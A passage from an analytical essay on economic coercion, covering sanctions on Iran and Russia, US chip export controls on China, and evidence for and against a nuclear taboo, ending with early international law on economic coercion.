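In July 2015 Iran agreed to give up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and nearly all its enriched uranium. The EU lifted the messaging restrictions the following January, after international inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps (Swift (2016)). Defenders of sanctions regard this as their best recent success. Critics point out that Iran greatly expanded its enrichment programme while under sanctions, and that the talks advanced only once Washington accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. Both accounts can be true. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, Iran could avoid a large loss by agreeing, and the United States had reduced its demand to something Iran valued less than avoiding that loss.

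The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. It then issued twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment and to Iran's support for armed groups across the Middle East. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks for a second time that November. Iran's oil exports fell from more than 2 million barrels a day to less than half a million at times in 2019 and 2020. The loss was at least as severe as in 2012, but Iran did not accept the demands. It began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons.

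Iran's oil exports also recovered, and by early 2026, before the American naval blockade, they had made up most of the decline since 2018. Tanker crews switched off their tracking signals or moved cargo to other ships at sea, and small Chinese refineries with little business in dollars bought most of the oil. Financial sanctions had cut the trade sharply for about two years but could not keep it down once buyers found ways to pay outside the dollar system.

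### Russia's banks and reserves

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, called exclusion from SWIFT a "financial nuclear weapon" and a last resort. The next day, the United States, the European Commission and several allies announced that they would use it. SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March, and three more in June, including Sberbank, the country's largest. The EU left Gazprombank connected because European companies used it to pay for Russian gas.

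The same announcement covered the reserves of Russia's central bank. A central bank keeps most of its foreign reserves as bonds and deposits with institutions abroad, whose governments can order them to refuse its instructions. Russia had about $640 billion in reserves, including gold held in Russia, and lost the use of almost half. *Belgium's ‘Golden Goose’ Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine* (Firestone, 2026) puts the frozen part at $300 billion, while *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year* (The Brussels Times, 2026) puts it at about €300 billion, roughly a tenth more.

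At first the effect was severe. The rouble lost more than a third of its value within two weeks, and the central bank doubled its interest rate to 20 per cent and restricted transfers abroad. The currency recovered within about two months. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year, but it shrank by less than 2 per cent and then grew by about 4 per cent a year in 2023 and 2024. Much of this growth came from military spending. Russia also kept selling oil and gas at high prices, which brought in new foreign currency while its reserves stayed frozen.

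The sanctions have so far failed to coerce Russia, which was still fighting in November 2026. They have worked better as denial, because they have kept the Russian state from using reserves that it could have spent on imports or on supporting its currency. It is difficult to say how much this has weakened its army.

Most of the frozen reserves are at Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities for banks and governments. When a bond that Russia holds matures, the issuer pays Euroclear, which is not allowed to pass the money on. The cash has piled up, and Euroclear earns interest on it. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that sanctioned Russian assets made up €202 billion of the company's €241 billion balance sheet. The €202 billion includes assets of Russian owners other than the central bank. Euronews (2025) put the central bank's assets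 at Euroclear at €185 billion, with another €25 billion in private banks in the EU. Euroclear earned €2.3 billion in interest on the Russian assets in the first half of 2026, and by then it had paid the EU about €6.6 billion from such profits for the benefit of Ukraine.

Until December 2025 all 27 EU members had to agree every six months to keep the reserves frozen, so any one of them could have released the money. The EU then adopted a regulation under an emergency treaty provision that requires only a qualified majority. The reserves now stay frozen without a vote every six months, even if the EU's other economic sanctions on Russia end (Mayer Brown, 2025).

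Governments have not agreed to confiscate the money. In December 2025, EU leaders considered a loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen assets, but decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Euroclear welcomed this decision in its *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026). The Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, had led the opposition to the asset-backed loan because he feared the legal and financial risks. On 18 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to lend Ukraine up to €45 billion more, again by borrowing on the markets. Ukraine would repay the principal only if Russia pays reparations (The Brussels Times' *EU proposes €45b funding boost for Ukraine amidst €70b shortfall in 2027* (2026)). The Commission also wants to use more of the future interest on the Russian assets to repay such loans.

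Some advocates of taking the assets think it can be done lawfully. Firestone argues that part of the cash that has built up under the sanctions does not belong to Russia, and that Russia's own money could go towards the reparations it owes. At a European Parliament hearing on 19 November, Euroclear's managing director, Edwin De Pauw, replied that no proposal had yet explained how the EU would absorb the risk to financial institutions. The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026) reports his warning that investors might demand more to keep their money in Europe. Euroclear has an interest in saying this, because it depends on the confidence of foreign owners and would face Russian retaliation. A Moscow court has already ruled for Russia's central bank in a claim against the company, and in October Euroclear put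 the cost of Russian countermeasures at €233 million. But the danger it describes is real for any hub that depends on foreigners choosing to use it.

### Lists, letters and foreign-made goods

Export controls start from a list of goods. The main American one is the Commerce Control List, kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which gives each controlled item a code. The most advanced computing chips, for example, fall under 3A090. A seller uses the code and the destination to check whether the sale needs a licence. Many of the codes come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom in 1996. Its members agree on common lists, but each decides on individual sales itself. Most ordinary goods are not listed, and companies can ship them to most countries without a licence.

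The bureau also controls exports by recipient. Its Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people to whom Americans may not send specified goods without a licence. For many of them, the requirement covers everything subject to the American regulations, however ordinary. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name without a criminal conviction if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. For most entries, the bureau refuses licences by default.

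The government normally publishes a notice when it changes either list. The Commerce Department can act faster by telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular product, destination or use, even if the published rules do not require one. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, after the wording of the regulations. It binds the company at once, but not competitors that have not received one.

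On 26 August 2022 the department sent such a letter to Nvidia, the American designer of most of the world's AI chips, about selling its most powerful chips at the time, the A100 and H100, to China and Russia. The public learned of it only because Nvidia had to inform its shareholders. In April 2025 another letter stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the published limits, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. The following month the department sent letters about sales to China to the main suppliers of chip-design software. It withdrew them about five weeks later as part of a truce in which China agreed to ease its own controls on rare earths, even though Congress had justified the power to send such letters by security risks.

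The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad. A chip with no American parts may still have been designed with American software and made on American machines. Under the rule, such a chip can count as a product of American technology and require an American licence, even for a sale from Taiwan to China. The basic rule dates from 1959, but it was fairly narrow until 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security began writing broader versions for particular targets.

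The legal claim is contentious because the sale takes place entirely between foreign companies, but a Taiwanese chipmaker has good reason to obey. A few American firms dominate chip-design software and several kinds of manufacturing equipment, and a factory needs their spare parts and engineers long after it has bought the machines. The chipmaker depends on these firms much as a European bank depends on its New York account.

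### Huawei

The United States used alleged violations of financial sanctions as grounds for export controls on Huawei, which makes phones and telecommunications equipment. In January 2019, American prosecutors accused the company of getting banks to clear prohibited dollar payments by deceiving them about its business in Iran. The Commerce Department cited those charges when it added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019.

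This stopped many American suppliers from selling to Huawei, and new Huawei phones lost Google's apps. But Huawei could design its own chips and have TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, make them. In May 2020 the bureau applied the foreign direct product rule to chips Huawei designed. Huawei could still buy standard chips from other foreign designers, so in August the bureau extended the rule to almost any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC, which had earned about a seventh of its revenue from Huawei, stopped supplying it in September.

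In the second quarter of 2020 Huawei sold more smartphones than any other company. It sold off Honor, its cheaper phone brand, that November, and its revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021. Few export controls have harmed a large company so quickly. The controls on Huawei had little effect on its networks business, though, and the harm did not last. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which American officials had not expected so soon. By 2024 its revenue was close to the 2020 level, and it had become China's leading designer of AI chips.

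The controls were also looser than they appeared. Documents released by Congress show that between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved licences worth $61 billion for companies supplying Huawei, mostly with less advanced goods. President Trump had said in 2019 that Huawei might be part of a trade deal with China. His officials described the listing as a national security measure, which would make it denial, but Trump evidently saw some value in it as coercion.

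### Chip controls on China

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department extended its controls from one company to China as a whole. It required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, and it used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made outside the United States. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The controls were a form of denial, since the administration named nothing that China could do to have them lifted.

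The department could not do all of this alone, because ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, is Dutch, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023 after American pressure. American controls would probably have achieved much less if China could have bought the same equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies.

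Companies soon adapted to the published limits. Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips and legally sold the modified versions in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2,048 of them to train the model behind R1. R1 surprised American investors in January 2025 by performing nearly as well as the best American models. The department had already closed this loophole in late 2023 by changing how it measured chip performance. The same revision required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going.

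American policy then changed direction more than once. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but allowed them again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share. Selling the H200 is hard to defend as a way of denying China advanced technology, because a payment to the Treasury does not reduce any danger the chip poses in Chinese hands.

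The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also left companies unsure whether they could sell to Chinese-owned firms outside China. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance to settle the question. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), the bureau confirmed that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed. A subsidiary in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates therefore needs a licence if its ultimate parent is in China. Genuine data-centre operators that already had such chips could keep using them until further notice. The bureau also pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig thinks may signal stricter enforcement.

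Defenders of the controls can point to production figures. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He has little reason to exaggerate the success of American policy, so his remark is fairly strong evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese developers, although they have plainly not stopped them.

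Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the restrictions could strengthen China's own chipmakers, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*. He called the policy a mistake that would be "hard to unwind". (Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, but the resignation lasted 11 days, according to Betz's *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (2026).) He has an obvious commercial interest. Even after four years of controls, customers headquartered in China provided about 8 per cent of Nvidia's revenue ($7.9 billion) in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). But Huawei's recovery gives his argument some support, because the controls left Chinese buyers with few alternatives to domestic chips. The controls may well weaken Chinese AI companies for some years while strengthening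 the industry that will eventually supply them.

Smuggling reduces the effect further. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Observer reports that the Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, over possible smuggling. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November 2026 that consensus was growing in favour of limiting chip exports to China (The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026)).

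Chinese companies could also use the chips without importing them by renting computing capacity in data centres abroad, including in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. It is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

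Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them, while large AI developers use many thousands. Sales of such chips to roughly 40 countries already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those countries. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on AI models.

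The new rule is meant to give the government some of the continuing control over chips that it has over dollars. A chip already in a data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator starts renting it to Chinese customers, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the bureau can also impose the requirement on a particular company by notifying it. But there is no intermediary between a data centre and its customers, as there is with correspondent banks in dollar payments. The bureau expects exporters to obtain records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership, and to treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign. An operator may still be able to hide a customer for some time.

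Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The law firm advises companies affected by the rule. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to keep serving their Chinese customers. Those that continue without one may be unable to buy more American chips.

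## What the nuclear taboo is and how strong it is

In the disputes over chip controls, officials and companies argued mainly about whether the controls worked, and few claimed that a government must never use such measures. American officials have talked about nuclear weapons differently since the early 1950s, and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald built her case for a nuclear taboo largely on records of what they said in private. Other scholars attribute the non-use of nuclear weapons to fear of retaliation, the weapons' limited military value or concern for reputation. Surveys raise further doubt about the taboo, because many ordinary Americans say they would approve of using nuclear weapons.

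### What makes non-use a taboo

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) defines the taboo as a shared belief about using nuclear weapons, distinct from the record of non-use, since a country may leave a weapon unused for decades simply because no occasion arises. In her account, the belief forbids using nuclear weapons first, but not owning them or threatening to use them. Governments have done both throughout the period of non-use.

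Tannenwald looked at how officials argued to tell whether a taboo or ordinary calculation was restraining them. Officials who cared only about material consequences would discuss the number of bombs available, the targets and the risk of a wider war. If there was a taboo, some would also mention it or say that using the bomb was wrong. In her terms, the taboo works instrumentally when leaders who see nothing wrong with using the bomb avoid it because allies and voters would be appalled. It works substantively when leaders themselves believe that using it is wrong and would refuse even if nobody else objected.

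She also asked which side in a discussion had to justify itself. In 1945 the burden fell on the few officials who had doubts about dropping atomic bombs on Japan, but by the mid-1960s it fell on anyone who wanted even to study a nuclear option.

In Tannenwald's view, a strong taboo not only rules out an option but also leads people to see a small nuclear bomb as a weapon of mass destruction and an equally powerful conventional one as ordinary. It can also make other kinds of destruction look acceptable. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians later died of disease and a lack of food, clean water and medical care. The same effect may have helped governments think of economic pressure as mild, although Tannenwald does not make that argument.

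She developed the account in a 2007 book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, she traces the norm to grassroots antinuclear movements, states without nuclear weapons, the United Nations and the eventual stalemate between the superpowers. The American government resisted the norm for years, so the strongest state did not create it for its own convenience.

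### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

Tannenwald chose wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons without much fear of nuclear retaliation. She starts with Japan in 1945, when no taboo existed. After the firebombing of German and Japanese cities, most American leaders saw atomic bombing as a larger version of what they were already doing.

Five years later, American leaders hesitated to use the bomb in Korea. China entered the war in November 1950 and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. President Truman left the impression at a press conference that he was considering using the bomb, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington. A State Department official had warned in November that the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". The military chiefs also had practical objections. They had few bombs to spare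 from the defence of Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

The best evidence for the taboo comes from people who disliked it. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, and President Eisenhower thought they were a cheap way to end the Korean War. At a National Security Council meeting that March, he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use one given world opinion at the time. The two men were speaking in secret with their own advisers, so they had no reason to invent this obstacle.

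But it's less clear that the taboo decided the outcome in Korea. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan for a major attack on China, with atomic weapons, if the peace talks failed. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concludes only that the taboo prevented a casual resort to the bomb and so left time for other things to happen, not that it stopped Eisenhower.

Vietnam is a harder test of the taboo, because the United States lost that war without using its nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, defence secretary to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, said in a 1964 discussion that he could not imagine a case for considering them. In early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, the American commander set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington closed the group down for fear of a leak.

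President Nixon had fewer scruples. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides drew up Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge antiwar protests that October. Kissinger later denied that the government had considered using nuclear weapons in any actual crisis, but Tannenwald thinks the denial is overstated. In her view, Nixon did not think using them was wrong, but other people's objections held him back.

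By the Gulf War, officials were defending the taboo themselves. When Defense Secretary Richard Cheney asked about nuclear options in October 1990, General Colin Powell, the country's senior military officer, replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." That December, President George H. W. Bush decided not to use nuclear weapons even in response to an Iraqi chemical attack, though his government hinted to Iraq that it might.

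The United States made all of these decisions. Tannenwald acknowledges that a norm may have more influence in an open democracy, and that some governments may respect the taboo only because others believe in it.

### Why "none" is easier to keep than "a little"

The nuclear taboo covers even the smallest nuclear weapons, so the horror of these weapons does not come only from their size. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons weaker than the largest conventional bombs. Thomas Schelling was an economist who studied bargaining and conflict. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) asks why it should have been unthinkable in 1954 to use three small atomic bombs to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam.

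Part of his answer is that people simply feel that nuclear weapons are different. The other part is that enemies at war can rarely negotiate a limit on their weapons, so each has to guess where the other will stop. Both can arrive at "no nuclear weapons" without talking, and each can see at once whether the other has kept to it. A limit of five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT) has neither advantage, because nobody could explain why it should be five and not ten, and a general under attack could not measure the explosion before deciding how to reply. Once the first small weapon has gone off, there is no obvious place to stop.

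This argument explains why opponents of nuclear war also rejected apparently harmless uses. The neutron bomb was a small weapon meant to kill with radiation and do comparatively little damage to buildings. Critics feared that commanders would be tempted to use it for that reason, blurring the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Engineers proposed digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and in the 1970s some suggested setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground to make steam for electricity. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss the electricity scheme unanimously and without argument.

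Tannenwald's account of Vietnam includes an episode in which officials reacted the same way. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the military, described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. A nuclear explosion would launch metal projectiles or conventional explosives, so the target would suffer only conventional effects. In one version, the nuclear explosion would have taken place in the United States. The planners opposed every version. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off a nuclear explosive in war, wherever it exploded and whatever its effects.

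Schelling also treats the years of abstention as an asset that grows. In 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". In 1964 Johnson declared that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and pointed to 19 years in which no country had used one. A president who ended the record after 19 years would destroy something his predecessors had made some sacrifices to build. The record was 60 years old when Schelling spoke and is now 81.

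Schelling did not think the taboo would last by itself. Dulles had looked for occasions to weaken the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons when little was at stake, so that it would not get in the way later. Schelling admitted that nobody knows what would follow a first use. The horror of Hiroshima might return with more force, or the weapons might prove effective and become normal.

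### Deterrence, military value and reputation

The usual explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons is deterrence, in which governments hold back because they fear retaliation. This explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons against each other from the late 1950s. It does not explain why Britain refrained in the Falklands in 1982, or why the Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan, since neither enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nor does it explain why Argentina attacked British territory. Argentina's leaders probably assumed that Britain would never use nuclear weapons against them.

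A second explanation is that nuclear weapons were of little use in these wars. In 1967 a group of American scientific advisers known as Jason studied nuclear options for Vietnam and concluded that using them would bring no decisive military advantage. Although Powell talked in 1990 of not thinking about nuclear weapons, he had his staff examine the question. He recalls in his memoirs that they found it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single Iraqi armoured division. He had already doubted that nuclear weapons were practical on a battlefield, and the study convinced him that they were not.

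Tannenwald replies that views about military value were partly a product of the taboo. In Korea, officers who favoured using the bomb found suitable targets, and those who opposed it found none. American forces were poorly prepared for battlefield nuclear warfare, partly because Truman had shown little enthusiasm for it. Her reply is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to refute, because she can trace almost any practical objection to an earlier moral one. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, provides firmer support because he thought small nuclear weapons could have destroyed North Vietnam's ports, bridges and railways, possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused.

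The political scientist T. V. Paul offers a third explanation in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). He agrees that restraint goes beyond deterrence but thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. Nuclear-armed states keep plans for using the weapons, and most refuse to promise not to use them first. Paul describes an informal tradition based on reputation. A leader who used nuclear weapons against a weaker country would look brutal, alarm other countries and set a precedent that might encourage them to acquire or use the bomb. On this view, leaders follow the tradition because breaking it would harm their interests, and they might break it if the need were great enough.

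Eisenhower and Nixon fit Paul's description better than Tannenwald's idea of a prohibition that people hardly think of breaking, which fits McNamara and the officials who listened to Cohen. The two theories differ most over what a leader would do when facing disaster with an effective nuclear option, and there have been few such cases. Schelling was confident that if Iraqi chemical weapons had devastated American troops in 1991 and President Bush had felt compelled to escalate, Bush would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons. Bush's decision at the time suggests otherwise, but he never had to keep to it.

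### What people say in surveys

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the taboo by giving a national sample of Americans a fictional news story about a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria. The president could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and both options would kill the same number of civilians. The researchers varied only the chance of success, so that they could attribute any remaining reluctance to choose the nuclear strike to an aversion to nuclear weapons themselves.

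When both options were equally likely to succeed, few people chose the nuclear one. According to an early account of the results, Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), a small majority preferred it when its chance of success was 90 per cent and the conventional strike's was 70 per cent. Most of those who still chose the conventional strike cited the danger of setting a precedent rather than morality. This reasoning is much closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

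Sagan and Valentino then raised the number of deaths. As Parker (2017) reported, they wanted to recreate the choice the United States had faced in 1945, this time in an imaginary war with Iran. In the story, Iran has started the war and more than 10,000 American troops have already died. The president can march on Tehran, at an expected cost of 20,000 more American lives, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. The polling company YouGov put different versions of the story to a national sample. The results are in their article *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) and in press accounts of it:

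| Strike offered instead of the ground war | Expected Iranian civilian deaths | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Nuclear, with a diplomatic settlement also on offer | 100,000 | 40% |

Preferring a strike is a stricter test than approving of one. Sagan told a Harvard audience that about 60 per cent approved of the nuclear strike at 100,000 deaths and almost as many did at two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). The first two rows of the table, also given in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, bear most directly on the taboo. The deaths are the same in both, so the difference of about 11 points measures how much people mind the nuclear weapon itself. They mind it somewhat, but the larger finding is that most would accept killing 100,000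 civilians by either means. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* reported that the diplomatic settlement, which would have let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a figurehead, reduced support for the bomb more than the extra 1.9 million deaths did.

American opinion of the 1945 bombings has moved the other way. In a 1945 poll, 53.5 per cent of Americans supported dropping both atomic bombs on Japan, and another 22.7 per cent wished Truman had quickly used many more. By 2015 the figures were 28.5 and 2.9 per cent, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. People seem to find it easier to condemn a bombing in a long-past war than to reject one that might save American soldiers.

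In 2022, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino put similar questions to people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, describe this and related experiments as finding "shockingly high" support in Western democracies for strikes that would breach the taboo. But they also cite a survey in which 65 per cent of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons by treaty. Their own survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries found broad support for both nuclear deterrence and disarmament, often from the same people. They did not ask respondents to choose between strikes in a war, so the survey cannot show whether publics outside the West would accept a nuclear strike. It does suggest that people can loathe nuclear weapons in general and still approve of using them in a particular hypothetical scenario.

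It is uncertain how far such answers predict behaviour. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that the experiments rely on fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. In a real crisis, people would also hear from opposition politicians, allies and protesters. Sagan and Valentino's own 2025 study found that attitudes shift with the arguments people read, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford. Those attitudes would be harder to change if the public held a true taboo.

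Leaders may also be more cautious than voters. Reid Pauly (2018) examined the records of Cold War crisis games played by American officials and military officers, and found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. This matters for Tannenwald's theory because most of her evidence concerns people in office. The surveys still weaken her claim that the taboo works partly through domestic opinion. But Dulles worried largely about foreign opinion, which polls of Americans do not measure.

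*Nuclear Shibboleths*, a recent article in the journal *International Organization*, criticises the survey literature for sorting every motive into either rational calculation or moral belief. The fear of setting a precedent, for example, is a calculation, but it makes sense only if people already treat nuclear weapons as a separate category. In her later work, Tannenwald herself noted that theorists who stress self-interest could easily accept a taboo, because a convention against such destructive weapons is in nearly everyone's interest.

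### Russian threats and the state of the taboo

Russia has strained the taboo more openly than any country has in decades. President Putin placed his nuclear forces on special alert three days after invading Ukraine in February 2022. That September he said that he would use all available means to defend Russian territory, including land he was about to annex, and that he was not bluffing. In November 2024 he widened the circumstances in which Russia says it might use nuclear weapons.

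Other governments both threatened Russia and objected on principle. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, warned of "catastrophic consequences" if Russia used a nuclear weapon. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia joined the declaration. That month its army retreated from Kherson, the only regional capital it had captured, without using a nuclear weapon.

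Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but this is weak evidence that the taboo restrained it. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but its main supporters do, so Russia may have feared retaliation. Its commanders may also have seen little military value in a nuclear strike. Tannenwald has become more worried about the taboo, and in *Is Using Nuclear Weapons Still Taboo?* (2022) she warned that the world was beginning to forget what nuclear weapons do. Putin's nuclear threats did not break the taboo as she defines it, because she counts only dropping or launching a weapon as use. But if a government gains from such threats and suffers few consequences, others may conclude that nuclear weapons are more usable than they had thought.

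### What a similar restraint on economic coercion would need

The evidence supports a strong inhibition among many leaders and a much weaker one among the American public. It doesn't show that every leader must feel revulsion for the restraint to hold. Eisenhower and Nixon felt little, yet both expected to pay for other people's. That expectation in turn depended on a line that everyone could see and on a growing number of years in which nobody had crossed it. A comparable restraint on economic coercion would therefore need four things:

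- A recognisable act. Nobody has to debate motives or amounts to know that a nuclear weapon has exploded. Governments would need an economic act that they could identify as easily.
- Revulsion at the act. Enough people at home and in allied countries would have to find it repugnant in itself, even when it worked and even when the target deserved punishment.
- A record of abstention. States would need to have passed up the act when it might have helped them, for long enough that the first to commit it would be ending something of value.
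- An expected cost for the breaker. Leaders would have to believe that they would lose allies, trade or office by committing the act, even against a victim too weak to retaliate.

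## What international law says about economic coercion

A treaty could define economic coercion and forbid it. Governments have condemned the practice many times since 1945, but they have accepted few binding rules against it. A state may therefore stop trading with another for almost any reason, unless it has promised not to. The shortage of binding rules does not by itself explain why there is no taboo against economic coercion. The taboo against using nuclear weapons is much older than the 2017 treaty banning them, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

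### The UN Charter's ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, drafted in San Francisco in 1945, bans "the threat or use of force" against other states. During the drafting, Brazil proposed extending the ban to the threat or use of economic measures, but a committee rejected the proposal by 26 votes to 2.

Most international lawyers conclude from this vote, and from the rest of the Charter, that "force" in Article 2(4) means armed force. Article 41 allows the Security Council to order members to break off economic relations with a country, which it lists among measures "not involving the use of armed force". The drafters thus kept the League of Nations' economic sanctions and put the Security Council in charge of them.

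They did not settle whether a government could use the same measures on its own authority. A measure that does not involve force can still be unlawful, for example if it breaches the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. Governments that wanted a ban on economic coercion therefore turned to that rule.

### Declarations and promises from 1948 to 1994

In the 1960s, developing countries and the Soviet bloc tried again to have economic pressure treated as a kind of force, and Western governments again refused. The compromise was the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 24 October 1970. The declaration puts economic coercion under the duty of non-intervention, so that no state may use economic measures to make another give up the free exercise of its sovereign rights and to secure "advantages of any kind" from it.

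General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, but they can be evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that form when states behave consistently and believe the law obliges them to. The Arab oil embargo of October 1973 was an early test of the declaration. Two American law professors, Jordan Paust and Albert Blaustein, argued that the embargo violated it. Ibrahim Shihata, a lawyer for Kuwait's development fund, defended the embargo and pointed to the West's long record of embargoes. In 1974 the Assembly repeated the ban in the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which it adopted by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany voted against the Charter, though mainly because of its provisions on the seizure of foreign property.

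The 1970 wording came largely from the Charter of the Organization of American States (OAS), a binding treaty that 21 countries, including the United States, signed in 1948. What is now Article 20 forbids members to use economic or political coercion to "force the sovereign will of another State" and gain advantages from it. This is probably the clearest treaty ban on economic coercion, but it has had little visible effect. The United States began its embargo on Cuba in 1960, while both countries belonged to the OAS. In 1964 the OAS told its members to suspend trade with Cuba, except in food and medicine. The Charter provides no court where members can sue one another over Article 20.

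In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 European states made a similar pledge to refrain from economic coercion designed to subordinate another signatory's sovereign rights "to their own interest". They also made clear that the document was not a treaty.

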